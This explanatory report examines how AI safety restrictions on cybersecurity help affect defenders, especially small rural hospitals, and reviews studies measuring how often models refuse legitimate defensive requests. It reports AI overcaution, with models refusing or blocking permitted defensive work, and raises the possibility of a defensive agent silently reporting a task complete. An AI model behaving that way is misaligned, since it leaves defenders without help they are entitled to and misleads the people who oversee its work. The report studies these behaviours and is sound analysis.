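# Who bears the cost when AI safety restrictions block legitimate defensive security work

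## How AI safety restrictions meet defensive security work

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find flaws in software, take malicious programs apart and read through the records that an intruder leaves behind. Attackers want the same help, so the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity. These restrictions also stop some of the people whose job is to protect computer systems. Who bears the cost of a blocked request depends largely on what those people can do next. A large bank may have a second model ready, or an agreement with the developer that loosens the restrictions, while a small rural hospital with one or two IT staff may have neither.

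### What defenders do, and why it resembles attack

Much of a defender's work is finding and repairing ("patching") software flaws before anyone exploits them. Defenders also analyze malware to learn what it does and how to remove it. After an intrusion, they search the logs to learn how the intruder got in, what the intruder accessed and whether the intruder is still in the system. They also attack their own systems, with permission, in exercises called penetration tests.

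All of this requires knowledge of attacks. An analyst who finds a malicious program that comes back after every restart may well ask a model "how does this persistence mechanism work?" *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses that question to show that defenders trying to remove such a program share a vocabulary with attackers trying to build one. Their work overlaps too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how AI developers could favor defenders, pairs offensive capabilities with defensive ones. It matches writing malware with writing security tools, and finding a way into a system with finding the weakness and closing it. An automated penetration test, for example, finds the same weaknesses whether an attacker or a defender runs it.

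A request to an AI model is dual-use if the answer would help both defenders and attackers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to scan private code for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common weaknesses in web applications. If a programmer at the company that owns the code and an intruder who had stolen a copy both asked for this scan, the model would give them the same results, which the programmer would use to make repairs and the intruder to choose a way in.

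They also extend the request in steps. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack, and the scan contributes a little. If the user also asks for an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw), the model does the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to find vulnerable servers on the internet and run the exploit against them, a human has hardly anything left to do. Banning that last request hinders defenders very little, but banning exploits hinders them more because penetration testers write exploits to prove that a flaw matters.

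Asking users about their purpose does not reliably show whether a request is legitimate, because attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two versions of a request to use a set of cloud credentials to collect files with words like "password" in their names and then wipe the activity logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other, although only the introductory words differed. They conclude that a refusal policy should rest on the technical content of a request and weigh what it offers attackers and defenders.

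### Refusals, classifier blocks and reserved models

One layer of restriction is trained into the model itself. Linder and colleagues explain that developers usually write a detailed policy and then train the model on examples derived from it, some from people and some synthetic. This training produces refusals, in which the model does not help or helps only in vague terms. Vague refusals are easy to overlook, but Campbell and colleagues count generic guidance without actionable detail as a refusal, alongside a flat "I can't help with that".

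A second layer is the classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers. It can impose a classifier block regardless of what the model would have done. Anthropic has published the categories it used for Claude Fable 5, a generally available model with strong cyber abilities.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; developing or debugging malware; evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
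| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Patching; log analysis; incident response; taking malware apart | Allow, apart from false positives |

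These categories can be hard to tell apart. Taking malware apart is benign and debugging it is prohibited, so an analyst who repairs a damaged sample to watch it run would seem to be doing prohibited work. Anthropic also blocks some harmless work on purpose. Under what it calls a "safety margin", a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which means more false alarms and fewer dangerous misses. The company set this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. When it later examined one reported way around the safeguards, it found that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

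An over-refusal occurs when an AI system refuses or blocks a legitimate request. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, argues that every refusal policy will produce some over-refusals and let some attackers through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

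The remaining layer depends on who the user is. Companies reserve some models and functions for people and organizations they have vetted through a verification program. Those who pass receive an access tier, a level of permission that loosens the restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak are two such schemes. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and classifier blocks during permitted work.

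*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% under ordinary conditions and 2.0% for approved users, for whom OpenAI removes the filters outside the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserves for a higher tier, completed 95.0%. For these requests, the filters made almost no difference, and the model's own training did nearly all of the blocking. However, OpenAI chose tasks close to the offensive end, so the results are a poor guide to how the models respond when someone asks for help with a firewall.

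### Why companies impose the restrictions

AI companies explain these restrictions first by pointing to how fast their models have improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking exercises) rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model might write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. Because attack and defense often draw on the same knowledge, it did not think any single safeguard would be enough, so it combined trained refusals, monitoring and vetted access.

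Anthropic justifies holding back its strongest models mainly as a way to give defenders more time. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the purpose was to let them find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. The company also considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a user who can type anything has much more room to try to steer the model toward an attack than one who receives only a finished patch.

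Linder and colleagues argue that the benefits of defensive help are spread across many ordinary users, while a small fraction of attacks, often by highly capable groups, causes a disproportionate share of the harm. A developer who sees the problem this way could rationally accept many over-refusals to prevent one very bad attack. Irregular points out that strict policies also drive customers away, while loose ones put the provider's reputation at risk.

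Neither company claims that the restrictions are harmless. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive uses. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it also denied that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria that would admit legitimate defenders "large and small". Any criteria will still exclude some people. *Asymmetry by Design* criticizes developers for judging a capability by its possible misuse without asking which defenders could safely adopt it. Yet the report's own worked example for a potentially high-risk system excludes small businesses, because they score low on both readiness to use such tools and importance to everyone else.

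### What a block can cost

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder was an AI agent, a model that carries out long series of actions on its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the responders first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands and exploit code. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, outside the developer's filters, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

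The most immediate effect of a block is lost time. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, observes that after each refusal an analyst must go back to working by hand, which matters most during an attack. Talos says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face does not report a delay, so the length of any delay is unknown.

Some refusals leave defensive work undone. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or find another method, but Campbell and colleagues point out that a defensive AI agent may be unable to do either. It could fail silently and report the task complete while the system stays exposed. They infer this from data on human users and did not test an agent, but the concern seems fair as more defensive work is automated.

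A block can also make a defender pay for a substitute, whether hardware for an open-weight model, rented computing capacity, or people who know how to run either. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting such models, was able to switch to one, but Talos notes that most organizations could not have done so at short notice.

The most serious harm from blocking defensive work, and the hardest to trace, is a higher chance of a breach. This happens when the blocked work would have closed the route an attacker later uses. The Hugging Face case is not an example, because the intruder was already inside when the safeguards interfered. The company also said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

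The organization that made the request pays, at least at first, for the lost time and for whatever it uses instead of the model. A breach also affects people outside the organization. Patients may find their hospital closed to emergencies, customers may lose control of their personal data, and taxpayers may have to fund the repair of a town's computers. These people asked the model for nothing and will probably never learn that it refused. The dispute over AI restrictions is about what economists call incidence, meaning who ends up paying for a rule, as opposed to whom the rule is addressed to.

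### Two rival answers

One view is that restrictions burden the weakest defenders most. When access comes in tiers, "the little guy tends to lose", according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that only about fifty critical-infrastructure organizations could use Mythos in its first two months, while many smaller firms already lacked adequate security resources. Organizations below what the security strategist Wendy Nather calls the security poverty line have too few resources to protect themselves adequately, and they are also the least able to buy a substitute. The opposing view is that the weakest defenders gain most from restrictions, because they could not withstand the attacks that restrictions prevent. A column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security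 Institute found Mythos most dangerous to weakly defended systems, and the column judges small and medium-sized companies the most exposed. Small towns, schools and utilities often lack basics such as an inventory of their own equipment. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026) reports that even if they had an advanced model, they probably could not fix all the flaws it found. On this view, weak defenders lose little from a restriction because they could hardly have used the tool, and they benefit because it also keeps the tool from attackers.

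Both answers could be partly right, since one concerns the help that defenders lose and the other concerns the attacks that restrictions prevent. Experts told Axios for *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that good defense does not require the most advanced models, which would somewhat weaken the first answer. Talos believes attackers already turn to open-weight models, which would weaken the second.

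A refused request leads to a loss only if each of several conditions holds. The defender starts with a certain amount of staff, money and time, and a model or filter blocks a legitimate request. The defender must then fail both to get the work done another way and to qualify for an access tier that would lift the restriction. Protection must also fail to arrive indirectly, whether through a patch written by someone better equipped or through a managed security provider, a firm that runs security for other organizations under contract. An attacker must then find the gap, using whatever tools the restrictions leave available. Some attackers may come because stronger targets have become too difficult, which criminologists call displacement. The resulting harm falls on the organization or on the people who depend on it.

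## What organizations below the security poverty line lack

SC Media's *Influencer* credits Wendy Nather with coining the term "security poverty line" in 2011, when she was an analyst at the technology research firm 451 Research. She and Andy Ellis, the chief security officer of the internet company Akamai, took the idea to the RSA Conference, a large annual security gathering. Their *Living Below the Security Poverty Line* (2013) had the subtitle "Coping Mechanisms".

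Nather had worked both above and below the line. She ran security for a region of a Swiss bank and later for the Texas Education Agency, where she started with "a literal budget of zero, and no people", as she recalls in O'Donnell-Welch's *Q&A*. The agency had more than 50,000 outside users, according to her conference biography. Large organizations can therefore fall below the line too, although small ones do so more often.

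In Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023), Nather sorts what organizations below the line lack into money, expertise, capability and influence.

### The four parts of the shortage

Money is the easiest to count, but companies often set their security budget as a percentage of IT spending, which can be misleading because it hides how little they have. Cisco points out that 10% of a $50,000 IT budget gives a startup very little to spend on security. In 2019 Cisco, which sells security products, surveyed roughly 80 security professionals with Nather's help, and 84% said they could afford some, but not all, of the minimum security they needed.

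Mid-sized organizations in that survey were the worst off. Only 7% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 employees could afford the whole minimum, against 19% of those with 250 to 999 employees and 18% of those with more than 10,000. Nather wondered whether smaller organizations feel less of a target and so think they need less. The sample is also tiny, and that 7% may be only two or three people. The smallest size group started at 250 employees, which leaves out many of the clinics and town governments that people have in mind when they talk about weak defenders. *The Many Faces of the Security Poverty Line* (Farris, 2026), a blog post largely the work of Claude, criticizes the debate for still sorting organizations into those above the line and those below it. The survey slightly supports this criticism, since the mid-sized organizations reported the most trouble.

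Security professionals also disagree about which technologies an organization must have. When Nather asked them, the shortest lists named four and the longest 31. An organization without expertise cannot tell which list applies to it, so it does not know whether it can afford security at all. Free, open-source tools require expertise too, because someone has to install, configure and run them. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, summarized a talk in which Nather argued that most guidance and tools suit organizations above the line. A dashboard that shows an expert everything on the network is of little use to a part-time administrator who needs to find one problem and fix it.

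Capability, in Nather's sense, is the ability to act on good advice. An organization that does not run its own network cannot put controls on it. One that cannot change its systems gains little from a vulnerability scanner, because it cannot fix the flaws the scanner finds. Sometimes the obstacle is getting other people to cooperate. Kelley Misata, who founded a nonprofit that helps other nonprofits with security, told Cisco about a nonprofit's IT director who could not get anyone to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Interviews with ten people at the nonprofit showed that the explanations had been too technical. The staff adopted multi-factor authentication after the director presented it as a way to protect the people the nonprofit served.

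Organizations below the security poverty line lack influence over their suppliers. In the 2019 survey, 86% of organizations with more than 10,000 employees heard about relevant flaws and incidents from the affected supplier before they became public, compared with 60% of organizations with fewer than 1,000. Among organizations spending at least $1 million a year on security, 38% could always add security terms to a supplier's contract, compared with 17% of those spending under $250,000. Small organizations depend heavily on suppliers, so this lack of influence may matter more to them than the size of their own budget. Nather advised them to bargain as a group.

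### Newer measurements

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* is more recent and covers all sectors. In its survey, 46% of small organizations reported a lack of cybersecurity skills, compared with 29% of large ones. Small organizations, which the Forum defines here by revenue, were also twice as likely to report insufficient resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. By sector, 37% of nongovernmental organizations, 23% of public bodies and 11% of private companies reported insufficient resilience.

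The widest gap is in staffing. Among organizations with insufficient resilience, 85% lacked the people or skills they needed, compared with 22% of highly resilient ones. Part of this gap is probably circular, because respondents rated their own resilience and a manager who is short of staff will tend to rate it low. The skills gap between small and large organizations is smaller, at 17 percentage points, but easier to trust. More than half of small organizations did not report a shortage of skills, so size alone is a rough guide to who falls below the line.

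Healthcare has better evidence on organizations below the line. The Health Sector Coordinating Council is an industry body that works with the US government to protect healthcare from cyberattacks. Its *On the Edge* (2025) reports that 14% of healthcare organizations have fully staffed IT security teams, while 30% call themselves understaffed or severely understaffed. The council also interviewed 42 executives at clinics, nursing facilities and small hospitals in 31 states. TechTarget's *Understaffed, underfunded* quotes Jackie Mattingly, a consultant who worked on the project, as saying that rural hospitals have "two to five people doing the work of 20".

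### Security work at a 25-bed hospital

The US government lets certain remote hospitals with at most 25 inpatient beds register as critical access hospitals and receive higher Medicare payments. There are nearly 1,400 of them, judging by the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *National 2025 CAH Assessment Report Released*, which says that over 1,270 responded, or 92% of the total.

Jim Roeder is vice president of IT at Lakewood Health System, in a Minnesota town of about 3,000 people, and also its security and privacy officer. He told TechTarget that at a hospital like his, "all of us probably do five different job roles in a given day". Several of the executives the council interviewed rely on help desk staff for security, so the people who reset passwords and repair printers also decide which updates to install and whether a strange login needs attention.

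The more methodical part of the work is mostly keeping lists and following up on them. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) published an account of a rural health system whose IT and compliance teams began setting aside time every week to review findings, update documents and track repairs. They discovered that an important outpatient care application had for some time given some users far more access than they needed. Staff can find this kind of problem without an advanced AI model, but they need time to look for it.

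Many rural hospitals have not finished basic security work. *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape* (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025) reports results from more than 250 rural hospitals that took free security assessments from Microsoft. Only 43% met the standard for vulnerability scanning and timely patching, and only 29% adequately separated ordinary accounts from those with wider powers. Most did well on asset management overall, but fewer than 37% met the standard for managing laptops and other end-user devices. Microsoft sells products that address these problems, and hospitals chose whether to take part, so the figures may not represent all rural hospitals.

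Most organizations below the security poverty line cannot staff security monitoring overnight. Sophos' *The cybersecurity skills shortage in smaller businesses* estimates that round-the-clock monitoring takes at least four or five full-time staff, which at many rural hospitals would be the entire IT department. Sophos sells outside monitoring and benefits from a high estimate, but the need to cover weekends, holidays and sick leave makes the figure hard to dispute. Black Book Research's *Hospitals at Cybersecurity Crossroads*, a commercial survey of 187 facilities in 2025, found that 59% had no round-the-clock monitoring or no dedicated security team, and relied on untrained general IT staff to respond to incidents.

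Hospitals that can pay outside firms hand some of this work to them. At one hospital in Arizona, for example, a Microsoft partner works with the staff to configure the hospital's cloud systems securely. Someone at the hospital still has to choose the firm and check its work. Many of the hospitals in the Black Book survey outsource security without proper oversight, according to *Cybersecurity Crisis Looms for Rural Hospitals Amid Funding Cuts* (DeFord, 2025).

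Some equipment cannot be patched at all, and some cannot be patched by the hospital itself. The council found outdated systems that could not support newer protections such as multi-factor authentication. For scanners and other medical devices, a hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update, and it may also have clinical reasons not to update a device. Nather notes that a hospital will remove access controls from a system if necessary to save a life, and that a security chief who insisted on multi-factor authentication for all medical equipment would not keep the job for long. Staff can separate an old machine from the rest of the network and monitor it, but this also takes time and skill.

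Several of the council's interviewees said they spend 13% to 15% of their IT budget on security, but DeFord says the figure in the Black Book survey was often under 4%. The interviewees may have come from hospitals more committed to security. Either way, security competes with patient care for money. Roeder describes a hospital that can spend $2 million on cybersecurity or on a new CT or MRI machine that will bring in patients and revenue.

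### Which of this work a model would block

Most of these tasks involve no attack techniques. The table approximately matches a small hospital's work to Anthropic's published categories for Claude Fable 5.

| Work | What staff might ask a model | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up multi-factor authentication | How to introduce it without locking out the night shift | Allowed |
| Patching | Which of these 60 updates to install first | Allowed, apart from false positives |
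| Suspicious email | What an attached script does, and whether it ran | Allowed, apart from false positives |
| Possible intrusion | How someone got in, judging from these logs | Allowed, apart from false positives |
| Systems that face the internet | Scan our addresses and list the weaknesses | Often blocked |
| Old imaging server | Show whether an attacker could break in through this known flaw | Blocked if the answer requires a working exploit |

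A hospital would seldom ask a model to write an exploit. Few help desk workers would write one even with a model's help, and running it against a machine that patients depend on is dangerous. A hospital that wants a penetration test normally hires a firm, so the restriction would block the firm's testers. The hospital might then pay more or get a less thorough test.

The requests about the script and the logs are the most worrying because, although Anthropic means to allow them, they contain the attackers' commands and code, as did the requests that safeguards blocked at Hugging Face. A small hospital may send very few such requests in a year, and it will send them when a delay would do the most harm. Refusals of these few requests would barely change the hospital's average refusal rate.

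### Whether weak defenders would use an unrestricted model

Skeptics can grant all of this and still doubt that restrictions harm these hospitals much, because the staff have too little time for the work they already know about. According to the council's report, as quoted by TechTarget, most of the executives "know what needs to be done" but lack the capacity and resources to do it. An IT director at a Mississippi hospital told Microsoft that the department would have needed 18 to 24 months even to start on the main risks in its assessment. A model that found more flaws would add to the backlog. Nather made this point about the scanner, and it applies more strongly to a tool that finds flaws faster.

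The basics are also cheap compared with what a serious attack can cost. Burchfield and colleagues estimate that an independent rural hospital with about 50 beds and 200 computer users could fix its most pressing weaknesses for $30,000 to $40,000. Microsoft made this estimate with partners who do this kind of work, and it covers one round of repairs but not the staff to maintain them. Even at double the price, the repairs would probably protect a small hospital better than looser filters on a model that nobody there has time to use.

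AI could provide the expertise that these organizations cannot hire. Nather told Cisco in 2023 that automating detection and response can help, especially where the staff are junior: "You can make up for a lot of that expertise with the right automation." Executives may know that they should configure a cloud system securely, for instance, but not know how to do it. Burchfield and colleagues say that smaller hospitals lack the expertise to configure these systems correctly. A model that can explain each setting gives such a hospital an ability it did not have, while a bank that already employs specialists gains only some speed.

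This argument supports giving small hospitals AI more strongly than it supports removing restrictions, because restricted models already give most of the help needed with configuration, patching and account management. The argument that restrictions hurt weak defenders in particular has to rest on harder cases, above all intrusions. If a filter blocks an analyst at a large bank in the middle of the night, a colleague on the same shift can probably read the malicious script without the model. A hospital with no night cover may have to wait until morning. A single block could therefore do more damage at the hospital, even if the bank encounters a hundred times as many.

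AI agents strengthen the reply somewhat. The skeptics' case depends on a shortage of staff, and an agent can install patches and close unused accounts as well as give advice. But somebody has to supervise it, and 41% of the organizations in the World Economic Forum's survey named the need for human oversight as an obstacle to using AI for security. An agent also lacks what Nather calls institutional knowledge, such as which old server the laboratory cannot do without. And no agent can make a manufacturer update a scanner, so these organizations would still lack influence over their suppliers.

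Data on current AI use partly support the skeptics. The Forum found that 77% of organizations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, but that smaller companies, governments and nongovernmental organizations lagged behind companies with higher revenue. The most common obstacle, which 54% named, was a lack of knowledge or skills to deploy it. This is a problem for the reply, because the organizations that most need AI to replace missing expertise may lack the expertise to adopt it.

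Hospitals show the same pattern, though the best figures are about a different kind of AI, the predictive tools built into health records that hospitals use for tasks like billing and identifying high-risk patients. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* reports that 50% of critical access hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals. The gap was wider between independent hospitals (37%) and those in a larger system (86%). Having a parent organization seems to matter more than being small or remote, perhaps because the parent chooses the software and employs the people who run it.

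*Artificial intelligence in rural health care* (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025) lists insufficient IT staff, outdated hardware and poor broadband among the reasons rural providers lag. Looser restrictions would not solve any of these problems. Huang and colleagues also warn that people who turn to consumer AI tools for medical advice risk exposing private information on platforms that do not comply with US health privacy law. An administrator who pasted a server log containing patients' names into a chatbot would run a similar risk, however loose the model's restrictions were.

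Small hospitals make little use of AI today, but they may still have a use for it. *State of rural healthcare* (2025), a survey by the consulting firm Wipfli of 75 rural healthcare leaders, most from critical access hospitals, found growing interest in AI tools. Lakewood already uses generative AI to help its billing staff contest denied insurance claims. Microsoft built that tool with rural hospitals, and it could bring in money, which gives it an advantage over security in the competition Roeder describes. Lakewood's example suggests that a small hospital will use AI when someone else has built it into a product and the benefit is clear.

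The skeptics seem right about everyday work, where time and money are the bigger constraints and restricted models already answer most questions. The reply to them is stronger for rare emergencies and for hospitals with one capable but overworked administrator who could act on a good answer. None of these surveys counted how often small hospitals bring security questions to an AI model, so the size of either group is unknown. Such a count would also miss requests made by software the hospital already uses. The World Economic Forum notes that AI often arrives in software updates, as a new feature of an existing product. When a model refuses a request from such a product, the hospital's staff may never learn that the product made one.

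## How often models refuse legitimate defensive requests

The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses or a classifier blocks. A model that answers everything, including requests for ransomware, has an over-refusal rate of zero. The number therefore means little without the rate of harmful help, which is the share of harmful requests that get an answer.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for security help, and ten of them are attackers. A strict filter blocks all ten attackers and 12% of the 990 legitimate requests. A looser filter blocks nine attackers and 2% of the legitimate requests. The strict filter therefore blocks one more attacker and about 99 more defenders. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the attacker would have done and what the 99 defenders do next, which the block rates don't measure.

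Models also refuse legitimate requests from biologists. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 biology prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the framing of the task constant and varies only the biological risk. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that a model ought to refuse, and three models did not refuse every one. Such a model can score well on over-refusal because its safeguards are weak.

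### A test on real requests

Most safety benchmarks have counted every refusal as a success. Two benchmarks from 2024 measured refusals of legitimate requests. OR-Bench measures only this over-refusal, for language models in general, and CyberSecEval 2 reports a "false refusal rate" for cybersecurity. Campbell and colleagues describe the CyberSecEval 2 tasks as synthetic, in the style of practice hacking exercises. Synthetic prompts let researchers control the wording, but they reflect what researchers imagine defenders would ask.

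Campbell and colleagues instead used real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. The dataset has 2,390 conversations, each with one question and one answer. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. Because the organizers had authorized the defense, Campbell and colleagues treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as an error.

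| Conversations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a configuration more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorization / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |

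The attack vocabulary has 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Claims of authorization include phrases like "blue team", the usual name for the defending side.

The comparison between models has some uncertainty. The total of 291 refusals matches the three separate rates only if the 2,390 conversations cover all the models, or about 800 each. The paper calls the contexts identical but does not describe giving each model the same prompts. If students asked Claude harder questions, that would explain some of its higher refusal rate.

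### How the study detected refusals

A program searched each answer for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or "against my guidelines", and also counted warnings such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for" as refusals. A helpful answer about a firewall might well advise a student to block potentially malicious traffic, and the program would have recorded it as a refusal. This could inflate the refusal rates for system hardening and malware analysis in particular, since good answers to those questions discuss danger.

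Three of the paper's authors checked the program by labeling 200 answers themselves. The program marked 50% of the answers as refusals, while the three authors, by majority vote, marked 35%. The program and the majority agreed on 80% of the answers. These percentages imply that the majority rejected 35 of the program's 100 refusals and found five more among the 100 answers it had not marked.

About 12% seems a fair estimate of the overall refusal rate, although Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. Their conclusion doesn't quite follow from the checked sample, which must have contained a much higher share of refusals than the 12.2% the program found in the full dataset. Applying the sample's error rates to all 2,390 conversations removes about 102 false refusals and adds about 105 missed ones, so the overall rate barely changes even though a third of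 the refusals the program counted may be mistakes. This correction depends heavily on five answers and could easily be several points off. The rates for single tasks are less reliable, because the errors may cluster in some tasks.

The program would also have missed many vague answers, because none of its search phrases would catch one that contained no apology or warning. Yet the paper says that its total includes generic guidance without actionable detail. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the paper, calls the 12.2% "outright" refusals and says that including degraded answers would raise the figure. The post's description fits the search phrases better than the paper's does.

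The refusal rate for log analysis was zero partly because of how the program sorted prompts. It assigned each prompt to the first category that matched, checking malware analysis first and log analysis last. A question about malware in a log therefore counted as malware analysis, which left only log questions that mentioned nothing more alarming. The requests that safeguards blocked at Hugging Face also concerned a log, but that log was full of attack commands.

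### Vocabulary, authorization and subject matter

The prompts with and without attack vocabulary are different questions from different moments of the competition, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as semantically equivalent. A student who writes "payload" may be asking for something closer to an attack. The published rates imply that only about 118 prompts contained any of the 11 attack words and models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten, were for prompts that contained none of the words.

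Campbell and colleagues tested this more formally by training simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A classifier using both attack words and claims of authorization scored only 0.572. This is compatible with the large difference in refusal rates, because a word can nearly triple the risk of refusal but be too rare to account for many refusals. A classifier using task category scored 0.569, which suggests that the tasks with very high refusal rates contained few prompts.

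Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, scored 0.827 at predicting refusals. Refused prompts also clustered together. On average, models had refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one. Campbell and colleagues infer that the models reacted to a general resemblance to harmful content rather than reasoning about intent or authorization. Refusals did follow the subject of the request, but this doesn't establish that the models judged the subject badly. An embedding of a request for a password-guessing tool also captures what the tool does, so embeddings would also predict the refusals of a model that carefully weighed each request's technical content.

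The result on authorization attracted attention because it suggests that models refuse defenders more often when they truthfully say they are authorized. However, the program counted "our network", "pentest" and "defender" as signs of authorization, so a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, would probably have counted. The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50% for prompts with both an attack word and a sign of authorization, appears to come from about ten prompts.

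An experiment by Campbell and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence. They had a language model rewrite prompts to remove the claim of authorization but keep the technical request, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from 29 refusals to 18 on about 133 prompts. They do not report a control in which they reworded the prompts but kept the claim, or resubmitted them unchanged, and models often answer the same question differently on a second try. They also describe the rewritten prompts as ones the models had refused, and if they retested only those, the rate could hardly have risen.

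One of these prompts shows how hard it is to define a legitimate request. A student training for a competition tryout asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. Llama refused, then helped when the rewritten prompt mentioned "a cybersecurity challenge" instead. The student had a good reason to ask, but an intruder could use the same tool, so a developer could reasonably want its model to refuse both versions. Some of the 291 refusals look like errors only to someone who knows where the prompts came from.

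According to Campbell's post, models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that was already happening. This is the most encouraging observation for a hospital under attack, but the post gives no figures. Campbell also writes that the benefit disappeared once the prompt included attack vocabulary, which is hard to avoid when pasting in an intruder's commands.

### Whether refusals cost the teams anything

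Every team in the competition received a score, which made it possible to compare refusals with results, a rare opportunity. Campbell and colleagues write in their methods section that they computed the correlation between each team's refusal rate and its score, but they do not report it. They call for future evaluations to measure "operational impact", and their own data could have provided a first estimate.

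Even a strong correlation between refusals and performance would have been hard to interpret, because good teams may ask more advanced questions and so be refused more often. That would make refusals look harmless or even helpful. A better measure would track individual requests and record how long the student took to finish the task after a refusal. Without such data, the study shows that models refused defenders' requests, but not that the refusals made their defense worse.

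Like staff at a small hospital, the students were short of experience and time, and each did several jobs. But they had trained for the event and knew an attack was under way.

### Newer models and their classifiers

Searching for refusal phrases would miss much of what happens with newer models. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions. The article points out that this figure includes blocks Anthropic intended, so it is an upper bound on disruption, not a false-positive rate.

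The figure is also an upper limit across all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. If 4% of sessions concerned security, the classifiers could divert all of them and the overall rate would still be only 4%.

An informal test suggests that the rate for defenders may be much higher. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that his routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8 automatically. He gave no count, and these were his first trials of the new model. But Anthropic classes such tasks as benign, and they include help a hospital would want during an intrusion. The company acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", CyberScoop reported.

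A fallback is less harmful to the user than a refusal because they still get an answer, but that answer can be considerably worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test, run with all safeguards off, of finding flaws in open-source software. Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, made some progress on 80% of the targets, while Opus 4.8 did so on 38.5%. The difference is probably smaller for easier work, such as explaining what a suspicious script does.

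System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now compare how often safeguards block defensive work. For the Opus 5 card, published in July 2026, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from users of two earlier models, used an AI grader to pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how many of them each model's safeguards blocked. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer blocks than for Fable 5 but more than for Opus 5. The cards show the rates in charts and describe the differences in words.

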